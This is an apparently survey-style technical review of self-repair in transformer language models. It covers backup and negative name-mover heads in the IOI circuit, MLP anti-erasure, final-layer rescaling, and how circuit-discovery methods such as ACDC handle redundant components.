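In the Mary and John sentence, the name-movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Ablating the name-movers leaves them with less of a prediction to suppress. They attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less, which makes up part of the loss. To measure how much, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is then

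(y − x) / Σ(y − x)

where the sum runs over all later heads. The two negative heads together account for 39 percent. This is roughly consistent with the totals of Gong and colleagues, in which about half of the compensation from heads came from outside the eight labelled backups.

Copy suppressors also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 has less left to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. This repair lowers the token's logit, as 10.7 did before it was ablated.

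Backup heads also respond to the name-movers' output, but they work differently. McDougall and colleagues combined the name-movers' output weights with the later heads' attention weights to see how the name-movers influence where those heads attend.

| Type of later head | While the name-movers promote "Mary" | After the name-movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name-mover | Attends to "Mary" more and lowers its logit | Attends less, so it lowers the logit less |
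| Backup name-mover | Attends to "Mary" less, so it adds little to the logit | Attends more and raises the logit |

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the prediction of "Mary" itself. They took the part of the name-movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary" and removed it from the input that determines where the later heads attend. Most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference hardly changed, so something else in the name-movers' output must hold them back, but the researchers did not identify it.

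A recruited backup head adds a positive node to the circuit. If the circuit includes connections, the backup head also adds edges from the name-movers, whose output normally keeps it inactive. Copy suppression adds a negative node. It did not enlarge the IOI circuit after the knockout because Wang and colleagues had already found both negative heads in the intact model. A search that keeps only components that help with the task would omit these heads and so miss a large part of the repair.

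### Anti-erasure in MLP layers

MLP layers can also oppose what earlier components have added. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with two components, P and N. P adds x to a logit. N comes later, responds to P's output and subtracts 0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If one zero-ablates P, N has nothing left to cancel and its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x. By the formula for self-repair,

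−0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x

so 70 percent of the loss appears to have been made good, yet no component has taken over P's job. Rushing and Nanda call N's original behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

This compensation happens only if N responds to P. If an earlier component drives both of them instead, N keeps subtracting 0.7x after P is removed, and the logit falls by the full x.

The change in output after ablation can't distinguish anti-erasure from a true backup. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which a component x copies the input u. A later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. With erasure, f = −x and the output is always 0. With a true backup, f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is missing, so the output is always u. Ablating x therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Measuring f in the intact model distinguishes them, since f is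 −u under erasure and 0 for the backup.

Compensation in the Chinchilla model was most predictable after the ablation of attention layer 23. By that comparison, nearly all of this compensation came from MLP layers erasing less rather than from new heads growing.

Rushing and Nanda studied repair by individual neurons in the MLP layers, where each layer's output is the sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they picked out the neuron with the largest repair. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. So a layer can raise the correct token's logit overall and still contain the erasure that produces the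 repair after an ablation.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. On the 2 percent of tokens where head 30.8 had its highest direct effect, the top neuron in that layer repaired 10 percent of the effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the top neuron is whichever one repaired the most on a given token, and the largest of 11,008 changes is bound to be fairly large. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens.

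Rushing and Nanda are also cautious about the size of this effect. They estimate that around 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out. The repairs by the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's net repair. In Llama-7B, typically only the top neuron was an erasure neuron, so other kinds of change also contribute.

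The number of nodes anti-erasure adds to a circuit depends on what counts as a node. If each MLP layer is one node, it adds at most a few negative nodes near the end of the model. It added none to the IOI circuit's 26 heads, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running. If each neuron is a node, the relevant neurons change from prompt to prompt, so a list covering all prompts could be very long.

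### Was the response there before the ablation?

Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps to see whether a later component switched on at a threshold or responded in proportion to what was missing. A full ablation can't show this because it gives only two measurements of the component, one before and one after. Besides the test on GPT-2 small described earlier, they studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The task was to judge whether a factual statement is true or false.

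In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact, so they could move the core's activation gradually from its value on one statement to its value on the other, using a setting called λ. At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two values and no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. At each setting, they measured how much a later unit, such as a single neuron, contributed to the right verdict.

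A unit that switches on only when the core fails should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues mostly found straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is its fixed sensitivity to the core. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 in the intact model and 0.1 when the core is neutral. Making the core neutral therefore raises the unit's contribution by 0.5, even though the formula for that contribution hasn't changed.

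Of 81 later units, 52 had a reliably negative slope, meaning they opposed the core's signal, and 16 had a reliably positive slope, meaning they passed it on. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at two intermediate settings left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit equally well. They also chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the 52 to 16 split does not measure how common opposition is in general.

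The formula makes recruitment and anti-erasure look less distinct. A second unit with the same γ of −0.5, but with own equal to 0.5, would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the core is neutral, so it would look exactly like a dormant backup. It differs from the first unit only in that its own support for the answer cancels its opposition to the core in the intact model. It would still count as a new node, because a search of the intact model could easily miss a unit with zero net contribution. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a few heads of GPT-2 small, so it doesn't establish whether all backup heads are like this.

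### The final rescaling

The last mechanism requires no response from any head or MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda derive it for a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where nothing but the final rescaling comes after the head. Let r be the final residual stream, L the row of the output matrix for the correct token and S the divisor, which is proportional to the size of r. Then

logit = (r·L) / S

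Ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, so the residual stream becomes r + ΔH and the divisor becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r·L) / S′ + (ΔH·L) / S′

The first term equals the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor, is ΔDE = (ΔH·L) / S, so the second term equals ΔDE multiplied by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

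If the divisor stays the same, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE, so there is no repair. Suppose instead that the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29.

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides shows where that figure comes from:

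self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit + ΔDE)

The repair is proportional to what remains of the logit without the head. At the same ratio, a head that contributed only 0.1 would receive a repair of about 0.30, so ablating it would raise the logit by 0.2. This could explain some of the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda observed.

The rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. It also changes the gap between two tokens' logits by less than it changes one large logit. At a ratio of 1.02, an IOI logit difference of 3.56 would grow by only 0.07.

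The divisor tends to shrink because components often push the residual stream in similar directions. Removing a head that pushes the same way as the others makes the total smaller, and a replacement output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to restore its size. Rushing and Nanda checked how often this happened for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

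| Ablation | Share of tokens on which the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

These percentages measure how often the rescaling amplified the remaining logits, not by how much. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. But the type of ablation doesn't always matter this much. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three types changed the divisor by similar amounts.

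Rushing and Nanda estimated the rescaling's overall contribution by adding up the changes in all later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest of the self-repair to the divisor. For each token in a head's top 2 percent, they expressed that remainder as a percentage of the head's direct effect. They limited each percentage to between 0 and 100, and the average was around 30 percent in many layers of most models.

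The 30 percent figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares would be equal only if repair were complete. If later changes restored 60 percent of a head's direct effect and the rescaling supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, the rescaling would account for half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

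The rescaling does not explain the backup heads of GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues measured how much more important each head became, judged by the effect of ablating it, after the name-movers were removed. They then repeated the measurement with the divisors fixed at their values from the intact model. The eight documented backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. On this task, the rescaling mostly makes unrelated heads look like weak backups.

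Ahmad and colleagues found a still smaller role for rescaling in the true-or-false task. It could explain at most 4.5 percent of the response in the three units they checked. Those units also went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which multiplication by a positive number can't produce. But this result provides little evidence about ordinary ablation, because they replaced the core's signal with an opposite one, which need not shrink the residual stream. They say themselves that the check doesn't carry over to deletion.

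Rescaling adds no node to a circuit, but it can affect which heads a search keeps by changing how harmful their removal appears. Researchers can prevent this by holding the divisor fixed during the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda recommend as one way to limit unintended effects.

### Why would training produce backups?

The architecture alone explains the rescaling. Copy suppression is useful in the intact model because it lowers loss on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They suggest better calibration as one of three possible reasons negative heads form, but they haven't settled on any.

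Recruited heads are harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody ablates a model's layers during normal use, so protection against ablation looks like a waste of parameters. If the backups have other functions on other text, as those in GPT-2 small do, that would explain why training keeps them, but not why they compensate when the name-movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, causes the compensation. A network trained this way can't rely too heavily on any one component, so spare heads would be useful. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved this explanation, because the Hydra effect appeared in their Chinchilla model, which was trained without any form of dropout. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout might still make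 self-repair stronger or produce more backup heads.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. It was weaker there than in GPT-2, as one would expect if dropout encouraged it. However, the Pythia models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the output, while GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for both. Either difference could explain the weaker copy suppression. None of these papers runs a direct test, which would compare self-repair in two models that are identical except that only one was trained with dropout.

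McGrath and colleagues conjecture that "natural dropout" causes the compensation. If updates during training occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the loss has an advantage, even without deliberate dropout. Testing this would mean finding components that break during training and checking whether backups develop around them.

Two later papers compare models at different stages of training, but neither isolates the cause. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name-mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly while a model was fine-tuned on IOI sentences, until an abrupt change. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit had increased the number of backup heads, but leaves this for future work. The paper measures repair in logits, so a simpler possibility is that the figure rose because 9.9 contributed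 more and there was more to repair.

Ahmad and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The same later units compensated in both, so the effect predates instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, these units restored 22 to 27 percent of the lost verdict in the base model and 9 to 10 percent in the tuned one. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 24 to 25 percent and 8 to 11 percent. The base models gave much weaker verdicts to begin with, so the higher percentages don't mean that they repaired more in absolute terms. An origin in pretraining is equally consistent with dropout, natural dropout and a by-product of something else.

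### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, which doesn't involve damage during training. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. In their account of the name-movers and backups, for example, several heads can do the same job. The first to detect that the job hasn't been done does it and produces a signal that it is finished, and a later head does it if that signal is missing.

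Part of the evidence for iterative inference is that transformers build up their predictions gradually, and can remain fairly accurate even without their last layer. Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to their own output, by feeding what a head had added to the residual stream back into its input and running the model again. For head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium, the direct effect shrank, and it shrank further when they fed back three or five times the original output. Such a head behaves as if its output signalled that the task was complete. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of the two responses. Iterative inference doesn't obviously predict the heads that contributed more.

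The backup heads of GPT-2 small fit this hypothesis only partly. As expected, they attend less to names when the name-movers copy them. But if they were responding to the model's current prediction, removing the prediction of "Mary" from their input should have made them much more active, and for most of them it changed little. The hypothesis can hold only if the signal that the job is done is separate from the prediction itself. Rushing and Nanda's version allows for this, but none of these studies has identified such a signal.

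Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their hypothesis. Some work depends on a fixed order of steps, and later layers can't easily redo it. In the IOI circuit, for example, a copy of the S-inhibition step after the name-movers would come too late to influence them. They also have the impression that induction and previous-token heads don't get repaired, though later experiments have made that less certain. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

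### Is it an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that training doesn't push a model to behave sensibly in such a state, so some apparent self-repair may be accidental. They say they first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, and became more doubtful when they discovered the role of the rescaling.

The backup heads of GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name-mover heads in particular, not to just any disturbance. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching through 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt performance on the task and in how far it shifted the model's output. After removing each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown, and scored the ranking by the chance that a documented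 backup came above a head that wasn't one. Removing the name-movers gave a score of about 0.94, while the 16 matched sets averaged 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. The backups' response also grew as the researchers removed one, two and then all three name-movers.

Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core neurons well beyond their natural values in some runs, but between λ = 1 and λ = −1 the neurons stayed within the range that real statements produce. Later units already compensated within that range, roughly in proportion to the change, so compensation doesn't require extreme activations. However, a core neuron with its value for a false statement is still unnatural in a model that is otherwise processing a true one, and no real sentence may produce that combination.

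These tests make it unlikely that compensation is just noise from an abnormal internal state, but they don't show that any component exists to provide a backup. If ablation only removes an opposing effect that was already present, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, the repair is real but incidental. Whether or not training selected for compensation, anyone defining a circuit still has to decide whether to count a head that contributes nothing in the intact model but a lot after an ablation.

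## Must a faithful circuit include the backup heads?

A faithful circuit need not include the backup heads. It has to match the full model's score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and it can do that without a head that adds nothing in the intact model. Backup heads make a circuit larger only if it must also match the model after further ablations, or must contain all the components that would have to be removed to stop the behaviour.

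### One primary head and one backup

In an invented example, head P adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B adds nothing while P works, but adds 2.1 when P is removed. No other head affects the task, so the full model's logit difference is 3.

With B ablated, P alone still scores 3. The circuit {P} is therefore perfectly faithful, and no faithful circuit could be smaller.

It isn't complete, though, because when P is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model 2.1. Adding B to the circuit makes the two match, with both scoring 2.1 without P, 3 without B and 0 without either. B also passes the minimality test, since removing it lowers the score by 2.1 once P is gone. The smallest complete circuit therefore has two heads. Destroying the behaviour also requires removing both heads, because the model keeps 70 percent of its score without P and all of it without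 B.

Some search methods start with the whole model and remove one component at a time. Suppose such a search drops any head whose removal lowers performance by no more than 1 logit. If it tests B first, it drops B because removing it has no effect, then keeps P because removing P as well would lower performance by 3 logits. If it tests P first, it drops P because removing it lowers performance by only 0.9 logits, and then has to keep B. The search keeps one head either way, and the order of testing determines which.

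| Requirement | Circuit | Size in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Match the full model's score | {P} | 1 |
| Match the model after any further removals | {P, B} | 2 |
| Contain every head that must go to destroy the behaviour | {P, B} | 2 |
| Survive pruning with a tolerance of 1 logit | {P} or {B}, depending on the order | 1 |

The circuit {B} scores 2.1 out of 3, which makes it 70 percent faithful even though B does nothing in the intact model. The faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, including P, and losing P makes B respond. So we can't determine whether the intact model uses a circuit by running the circuit on its own.

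If a third head adds 1 once both P and B are removed, the complete circuit must include all three heads. Each additional backup of this kind adds another head to the complete circuit, while {P} remains perfectly faithful.

Suppose instead that ten heads add 0.3 each and none of them responds to the loss of the others. The full score is again 3, and a circuit that has to retain 85 percent of it needs 2.55. Eight heads reach only 2.4, so it takes nine. Ablating any one of the ten lowers the score by only 0.3, so each looks unimportant on its own, as P and B do in a search with a tolerance of 1 logit. But the smallest faithful circuit is now nine times as large. A faithful circuit has to be large when many heads share the work in the intact model, and heads in reserve don't have that effect.

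### What the backups add to the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a 13-head version that leaves out the eight backup heads, the two negative name-movers, two of the induction heads and one duplicate-token head. The smaller circuit's logit difference differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

The comparison shows that, for this task, a circuit can be very faithful without any of the labelled backups. It doesn't show that the backups do harm, because the two circuits differ in other heads as well. The smaller one omits both heads that support the right answer and heads that oppose it, so the effects of these omissions may partly cancel.

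Wang and colleagues included the backups to make the circuit complete. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, the 26-head circuit scored close to the full model, while the 13-head circuit often scored far below it. For example, removing the name-movers leaves the smaller circuit with no head that copies "Mary" to the output, but lowers the full model's score by only 5 percent.

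However, when Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads that their greedy search had chosen to widen the gap, the gap for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, nearly the model's whole score. The gap for the 13-head circuit was about as large. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left their interpretation to future work. Including the backups therefore makes the circuit match the model after the removals a researcher would think of first, but not after all removals.

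A circuit that passed every completeness test might have to be much larger than 26 heads. The full model always passes, because it matches itself whichever heads are removed. The minimality test does little to limit the size, since even heads with tiny effects passed it. So the 26-head circuit is neither the smallest faithful circuit for this task nor a complete one.

### Can a model contain two circuits for one task?

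If a backup head can score well on its own, a model might also contain whole alternative circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this is normal. They used DiscoGP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Its training objective rewards right answers, a small number of edges, and poor performance by the edges left out. After finding one circuit for a task, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. They set all edges outside a circuit to zero and call the circuit a sheaf if it still works.

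Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100 percent of sentences. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appeared in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent.

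Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads. In their view, both circuits are already active when the intact model does the task, whereas a backup becomes active only after an ablation. Their isolation test can't establish this, because they ran each circuit with every other edge set to zero, and a dormant backup could pass that test too, as head B's score of 70 percent in the invented example shows.

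Their results for the leftover edges also make it unlikely that the two circuits are independent. When they removed the first circuit and ran the rest of the model, accuracy was 46 percent, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet the rest of the model contains 93 percent of the second circuit's edges, and the second circuit is always right on its own. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or other edges in the model interfere with the second circuit. In both cases, the model can't rely on one circuit after losing the other, whereas Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model could do so with its sub-circuits C₁ and C₂.

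The smallest circuit in the study has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 86.7 percent of sentences. This is odd because 10.7 is one of the negative name-movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. Probably the isolated head has no input left to direct its attention, so it attends equally to every token. It would then lower the logits of all the words in the sentence, and lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

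Part of the variety comes from this lenient standard of success, under which "Mary" only has to score higher than "John". Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, with two training objectives. When they trained only for the right answer on the IOI task, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4 percent. When they used the stricter objective of reproducing the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, that figure rose to 34 percent, and the average circuit size rose from 320 to 499 edges.

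Pruning order matters in real searches too. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in order of their index, which is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied that order on the IOI task, with resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues ran their penalised search twenty times on the IOI task. The resulting circuits averaged about 930 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, appearing in every run is a strict test, since an edge with a 90 percent chance of appearing in each run would appear in all twenty only 12 percent of the time. The 11 shared edges also gave over 90 percent accuracy on their own, as one would expect of a core.

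The three-edge circuit comes from those 11 edges. Chen and colleagues point out that removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent. Edges that seem dispensable one at a time but are vital together are redundant, like P and B, rather than unimportant.

When the researchers prohibited all three edges, their search found no good circuits for the whole task, and average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent. The search found good circuits without the core only after they split the task into two halves, sentences that mention "Mary" first and sentences that mention "John" first.

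Low overlap in edges also doesn't imply that two circuits use different heads. Chen and colleagues report much higher overlap in nodes, partly because their search doesn't limit the number of nodes. Whether eight backup heads belong in a circuit is a question about nodes, so the 4.1 percent figure has little bearing on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani (2026), reports that two search methods produced circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task with an average node overlap of only 23 percent. But this disagreement between methods doesn't show that both circuits could do the task alone.

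### A counting argument for alternative circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why alternatives should exist. They assume that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. They then divide the space of possible sums into small boxes. With E edges to choose from, there are "E choose s" circuits of s edges, and their sums fall into at most

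(⌈2sb/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes. Here b is the largest effect that one edge can have on a logit, δ is the width of a box, and D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits recorded for each prompt. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must land in the same box, which means that they have nearly the same effect. If there are enough more, some pair in the same box will also have few edges in common.

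The counting shows only that some circuits agree with each other, since two useless circuits could also share a box. Showing that they are faithful also requires their logits to be close to the full model's. The theorem assumes that the difference is less than half the gap between the model's top two logits, so the top token can't change.

The counting argument also weakens as the number of prompts grows. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives fewer than 2^156 circuits of any one size. The bracket in the formula is at least 2, so with two logits per prompt, the bound on the number of boxes is at least 2^156 at 78 prompts, which exceeds the number of circuits. The graph used in the experiments has about 32,000 edges and therefore many more possible circuits, so the argument can cover far more prompts. Even so, the theorem only makes alternative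 circuits plausible, and the evidence for them in real models comes from the experiments.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a backup circuit is to remove the one already found and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to continue phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The researchers scored each model by its average logit for more than 400 nouns for people minus its average logit for a similar number of nouns for things.

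They ranked edges with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. They then added edges in rank order until the circuit recovered at least 85 percent of the difference between the two kinds of phrase. This took 1,342 edges in GPT-2 small and about 5,000 to 17,000 in the other models. When they deleted these edges and searched the rest of the model, the best new circuit in any of the four models recovered 0.04 percent. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked edges was almost as damaging, and the best new circuits recovered 1.6 to 5.6 percent.

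This result looks very different from the one on the IOI task, where the model kept 95 percent of its score without its name-movers, but the experiments removed different kinds of parts. In all four animacy models, the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important. If P and B in the invented example both depend on an earlier component, U, then removing U disables them both, however well B can replace P. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after losing any single MLP layer except the first.

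The animacy result is good evidence that these models have no route around a few early connections. It doesn't show whether later parts of the circuit have backups, but removing only late edges could test that. Punzo and colleagues say they can't rule out a backup that is spread over many more edges, or one that a search with a different objective would find.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They score a circuit from 0 to 1 by how closely it reproduces the model's logit difference on that prompt. They also removed each circuit and ran all the remaining edges, without searching those edges for another circuit. These complement circuits scored about as badly as random ones, around 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, and Wu and Barez conclude that the removed circuits were necessary.

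| | Chen and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues | Wu and Barez |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the missing edges' signals | Zeros | Signals from the opposite kind of phrase | Signals from a corrupted prompt |
| Measure of success | Share of right answers | Share of the logit difference recovered | Closeness to the model's logit difference on one prompt |
| Second search | Yes, with a penalty for shared edges | Yes, with the first circuit's edges deleted | No |
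| Result | Two accurate IOI circuits with 4.1 percent overlap | Best alternative recovers 0.04 percent | Remaining edges score about as badly as random circuits |

The results in the first two columns conflict less than they seem to, because both are consistent with circuits that share a few early edges and then diverge. Chen and colleagues discouraged shared edges but allowed them, and in the pair of circuits they examined layer by layer, the overlap was mostly in the early layers. Their three-edge core includes the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, and when they prohibited that core, their search failed on the IOI task as a whole. However, the two studies examined different tasks and applied very different standards of success.

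The complement test is the weakest evidence of the three. In the Rome experiments, the complement of one circuit failed even though it contained nearly all the edges of another circuit that works, so a failing complement doesn't rule out an alternative. Wu and Barez also found that complements failed whichever search method they used, including methods whose own circuits were not faithful, so a low score for the complement doesn't show that the removed circuit was the right one. Their measure also gives 0 to a set of edges whose logit difference far exceeds the model's, so a low score doesn't always mean the ability is gone.

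Li and Subramani raise a broader problem with necessity tests. Across five models and six tasks, they compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage. Circuits for different tasks largely consisted of the same MLP layers. A task can therefore fail when its circuit is ablated because the circuit contains parts that every task needs, so the failure doesn't show that the circuit is the only way to do the task.

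Wu and Barez do have other evidence for a common mechanism. For one IOI sentence, they compared seven circuits of at most 500 edges each: one found from the sentence itself, five from variants of it and one from an average over 1,000 sentences. All seven shared 66 edges. They also found that a circuit's size can depend heavily on the search method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their best method needed about 5,000 edges of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reach a score of 0.6, while standard EAP-IG needed about 200,000. The larger figure alone therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is highly redundant.

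### The case for leaving the backups out, and for including them

If the question is how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence, it is reasonable to leave out a head that adds nothing to the completion. A backup head takes over only when an experimenter has altered the model's state, and several of the IOI backups have other functions on other text. The circuit is then P, and the backup B belongs in an account of what happens when the circuit breaks.

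This position requires measuring what each head contributes while the whole model is running. A faithfulness test is not enough, because {B} can also score well in isolation. Unlike B, the IOI backups already contribute a little in the intact model, so an account of that model might still include some of them as minor name-movers. How many it included would depend on the cut-off.

Leaving out B is a serious mistake for someone who wants to remove a behaviour or predict what an edit will do. The circuit {P} implies that ablating P will destroy the behaviour, but 70 percent of it survives. Wang and colleagues defend completeness by arguing that an explanation should include both C₁ and C₂ because the model uses both. That argument assumes both sub-circuits run in the intact model, so it doesn't cover a dormant backup. The better reason to include a dormant backup is that the circuit makes wrong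 predictions without it.

It is hard to decide when to stop adding backup heads to a circuit, because an experimenter can ablate any combination of heads, including combinations that tell us little about how the model works. The greedy search found some for which even the 26-head circuit fails. Chen and colleagues object that labelling heads as backups is an unsatisfactory patch, because it treats redundancy as an exception that only ablation reveals. Their evidence that alternative circuits run side by side in the intact model is weak, as we have seen, but their objection seems partly justified for the IOI circuit, where much of the compensation came from heads other than the labelled backups.

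One can limit the requirement by stating in advance which ablations the circuit has to predict. For the IOI circuit, a natural choice is every combination of the three name-movers, including none. That gives eight cases, few enough to check. A backup would belong in the circuit if leaving it out made the circuit match the model noticeably less well in at least one case. The number of backups would still depend on how close a match is required, but readers would know what the extra heads are meant to explain.

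## Why do discovery methods miss backup heads, and what finds them?

Most methods miss backup heads because they test each part of a model while the primary heads are still working, when a backup contributes little or nothing. Searches that find backups start from the primary heads. They either measure which heads become more important once the primaries are removed, or look for heads that are active on the same inputs as the primaries.

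### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one by one, replacing the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted sentence. It then compares the predictions with those of the intact model using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It deletes the edge permanently if

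KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what the search has kept so far, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets.

By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Conmy and colleagues report that in one case, a two-layer model that continues repeated text, ACDC found better circuits when it tested lower-numbered heads first.

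Order can matter when the model contains an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough. Conmy and colleagues built one into a one-layer transformer whose two heads, x and y, both output 1:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the output is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off. ACDC deleted the connection from the first head it tested because doing so didn't change the output. The output then depended on the other head, so ACDC kept that connection.

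A dormant backup head differs from the OR gate, whose inputs are both on all the time, because the primary head's output reaches the backup and suppresses it. ACDC tests the edges into the output first. When it cuts the edge from the primary head to the output, the primary head's signal still reaches the backup, so the backup stays inactive. The cut therefore shows the primary head's full direct effect, and ACDC keeps that head. The backup's own edge to the output carries nothing useful, so ACDC deletes it. In the earlier example with P and B, the order of testing decided the outcome because the search removed whole heads. A search that cuts edges should keep P and lose B in either order.

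The results on the IOI task are consistent with this. With 50 sentences from one template and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Conmy and colleagues list name-movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads among the nine, although they later count the previous-token heads as missed. They don't mention backup name-movers.

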